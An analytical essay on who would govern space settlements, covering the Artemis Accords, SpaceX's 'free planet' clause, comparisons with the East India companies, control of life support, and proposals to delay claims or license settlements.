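The United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles, in 2020. The accords had 70 signatories by July 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026), but China and Russia have not signed. Signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They can also declare "safety zones" around their bases and mines, where others should avoid harmful interference. The zones are meant to be temporary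 and to respect other countries' right of access.

Marcuzzi and Terzi ask who will decide how large a zone should be and what will happen if a rival company enters it. If only a few icy sites are worth having, a zone that its owner keeps renewing could work much like a land claim. Marcuzzi and Terzi describe companies setting up zones, but the Accords bind only governments, so a company would need its government to declare one for it.

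### Mars as a "free planet"

Starlink has gone further than any government. Under its 2020 terms of service, customers agreed that Mars was "a free planet" and that "no Earth-based government has authority or sovereignty over Martian activities". Settlers would resolve disputes through principles of self-government set on arrival. The same terms put disputes on Earth and the Moon under Californian law, so the Mars clause would not have covered the lunar city that SpaceX now plans to build first.

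The space lawyer Antonino Salmeri argued that year that Mars was not a free planet, despite what SpaceX wrote. A company can't use a private contract to release the United States from a treaty. The American government would still be responsible for what SpaceX did on Mars and would keep jurisdiction over its registered spacecraft. The clause also covered only disputes about internet service. The clause is better evidence of what the company's leaders might want than of what they could lawfully do. But legal authority helps a government only if it can enforce it. In 1637 Charles I had a court order against the Massachusetts charter but could not carry it out.

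### SpaceX and the East India companies

Marcuzzi and Terzi think SpaceX is acquiring the kind of power that the East India companies once had. They compare its share of the mass launched into orbit with the share of shipping tonnage, mostly on the route around the Cape of Good Hope, that each company had in its best decade. Those companies got their monopolies from charters, whereas SpaceX won its position by cutting costs. The historical shares give some reason to doubt that SpaceX's lead will last, because the Portuguese, Dutch and English dominated the route in turn. Marcuzzi and Terzi accept that SpaceX could be overtaken, but they put it about ten years ahead of its competitors, which may be long enough for its practices to become the norm.

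They also see a legal vacuum in space like the one in which the old companies operated. Whoever arrives first will know more about working there than any regulator on Earth, and so will influence the rules. Governments already have a duty to supervise their companies, so "vacuum" is too strong for the law itself and better describes enforcement.

Their most persuasive point is that governments are reluctant to restrain a company they depend on, especially when a rival country has a similar company of its own. After the banking crisis of 1772, leading British figures thought the East India Company's collapse would ruin the empire. Members of Parliament, nearly a quarter of whom held its stock, once voted down a proposal to put it under the Crown. SpaceX and the American government showed how much they needed each other in 2025, when Donald Trump threatened to cancel the company's government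 contracts and Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, which carries American astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk soon withdrew his threat.

The comparison is weaker for settlement. The English company became a territorial power by taxing Bengal, and Mars has no inhabitants to tax. Marcuzzi and Terzi acknowledge this difference but argue that a company can accumulate power without native subjects. That is true of its power over its home government, but to govern a settlement, a space company would first have to bring all the people. The Dutch station at the Cape is a closer precedent, because its first free farmers were the company's own former employees.

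The East India companies also sold pepper, cloth and tea that Europeans already wanted. No one has yet found anything on Mars worth the cost of bringing it to Earth. Sending a kilogram even to low Earth orbit cost nearly $4,000 in 2025. A Mars settlement would have to depend on Starlink's profits and on investors willing to wait for a return, and it could fail if it lost either.

Finally, the English company's army could live on Indian harvests and taxes, while a Mars base would depend on shipments from Earth. The American government could stop those shipments by grounding rockets in Texas and Florida. London never had that much control over Calcutta. But the United States would need those rockets too, and a long interruption could kill the settlers.

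### Control of air and water

Inside a settlement, whoever controls the supplies would have even more power. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has argued since 2008 that conditions in space could favour tyranny. Settlers on Mars would depend on manufactured air, so the people who run the machines could threaten to cut it off. Dissidents could not leave and found their own colony, as Roger Williams did when Massachusetts banished him. Leaders would also have a good excuse for close surveillance, because one saboteur could kill a whole town.

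Cockell proposes engineering remedies as well as political ones. A settlement could have several independent oxygen plants, and habitats that could survive separately if their residents fell out with the authorities. However, duplicate equipment is expensive, and a small base might struggle to maintain even one plant. Several plants would also give little protection if the same company owned them all.

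One reason to doubt Cockell's conclusion is that a ruler would also depend on the engineers who make the air everyone breathes, and they could go on strike. Crews on submarines and at Antarctic stations also accept strict discipline without living under tyranny, although they know they will go home within months. If AI systems ran the oxygen plants, the engineers would lose their power to strike, and the ruler would need far fewer people's cooperation.

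### Delaying claims

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests delaying large claims to space resources until people better understand how to share them. Governments could ban such claims or require approval from many countries. These restrictions could take effect after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. That trigger might be met too early, because the space economy already exceeds $600 billion a year, about half a percent of world output, and most of it comes from satellites and the services that use them.

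Delaying space settlement would reduce how much of the universe we could reach, but only by a tiny fraction. As the universe expands, the region that ships could ever reach shrinks. Its radius is about 16 billion light years and falls by about one light year each year, so its volume falls by 3 ÷ 16 billion, or roughly one part in five billion, a year. Waiting a century would lose about one part in 50 million.

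Delaying settlement closer to Earth could do more harm. Many supporters of settlement want a second home for humanity in case of disaster on Earth. If the chance of a disaster that only a self-sufficient colony could survive were one in 1,000 each year, a 20-year delay would carry about a 2% risk of extinction. This is an argument against delaying towns, but not against a rule that let people build towns and stopped anyone from claiming whole asteroids or other stars.

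Rivals might also refuse to wait. MacAskill discusses this problem mainly for AI, where he thinks countries could cooperate because they deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating. Suppose two powers each gain 3 points a round while both hold back. If one grabs resources alone, it gains 5 that round, but in every later round both grab and gain only 1 each. Holding back then pays if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. Large launches are hard to hide, so cheating would be easy to detect. But if one grab could produce a permanent lead, there might be no later round in which to punish it.

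The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has lasted, but Marcuzzi and Terzi point out that nobody has yet found a way to exploit Antarctica profitably on a large scale. This suggests that agreements are easiest to reach before a frontier becomes valuable. MacAskill makes the similar point that a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement might meet little opposition now.

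### Temporary rules and agreed shares

MacAskill also proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless they are renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. Countries other than the United States joined partly because they knew the first terms were temporary.

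Expiry dates can discourage useful investment, because few people would build a mine or a home if they might lose it in 20 years. They also favour whoever is strongest when the rules come up for renewal. If one company already ran the only spaceport on Mars, the other parties would have little choice but to accept its terms.

Governments could avoid that by agreeing on shares before anyone arrives. Spain and Portugal tried this in 1494 with the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the lands beyond Europe between them. France, England and the Netherlands had no part in the treaty and later ignored it. An agreement that included every spacefaring country would be harder to ignore, but it would divide space according to today's borders and balance of power, and give no say to people who did not yet have a country or had not yet been born.

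### Revocable licences

Since governments must already authorise their companies' activities in space, they could license settlements for a limited period and attach conditions, such as elections or an independent court. Marcuzzi and Terzi note that Britain extracted concessions from companies when it renewed their charters, and suggest that governments could do the same through their contracts with launch companies. They also propose keeping a second launch provider in business, taking a minority stake in any company that runs critical infrastructure, and putting a public representative on its board.

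A company could respond to a strict licence by moving to a country with looser rules. Because Marcuzzi and Terzi doubt that governments will accept any measure that slows their national champion, they prefer ways to reduce dependence on it. A second provider would cost money, but it would reduce that dependence and make a threat to revoke the first company's licence more believable.

Revocation would also be more dangerous on Mars than it was in Virginia. When King James revoked the Virginia Company's charter, the settlers could keep farming under a royal governor. A government that revoked a Mars licence would need a replacement operator with the access codes, spare parts and trained staff to run the oxygen plant that same day.
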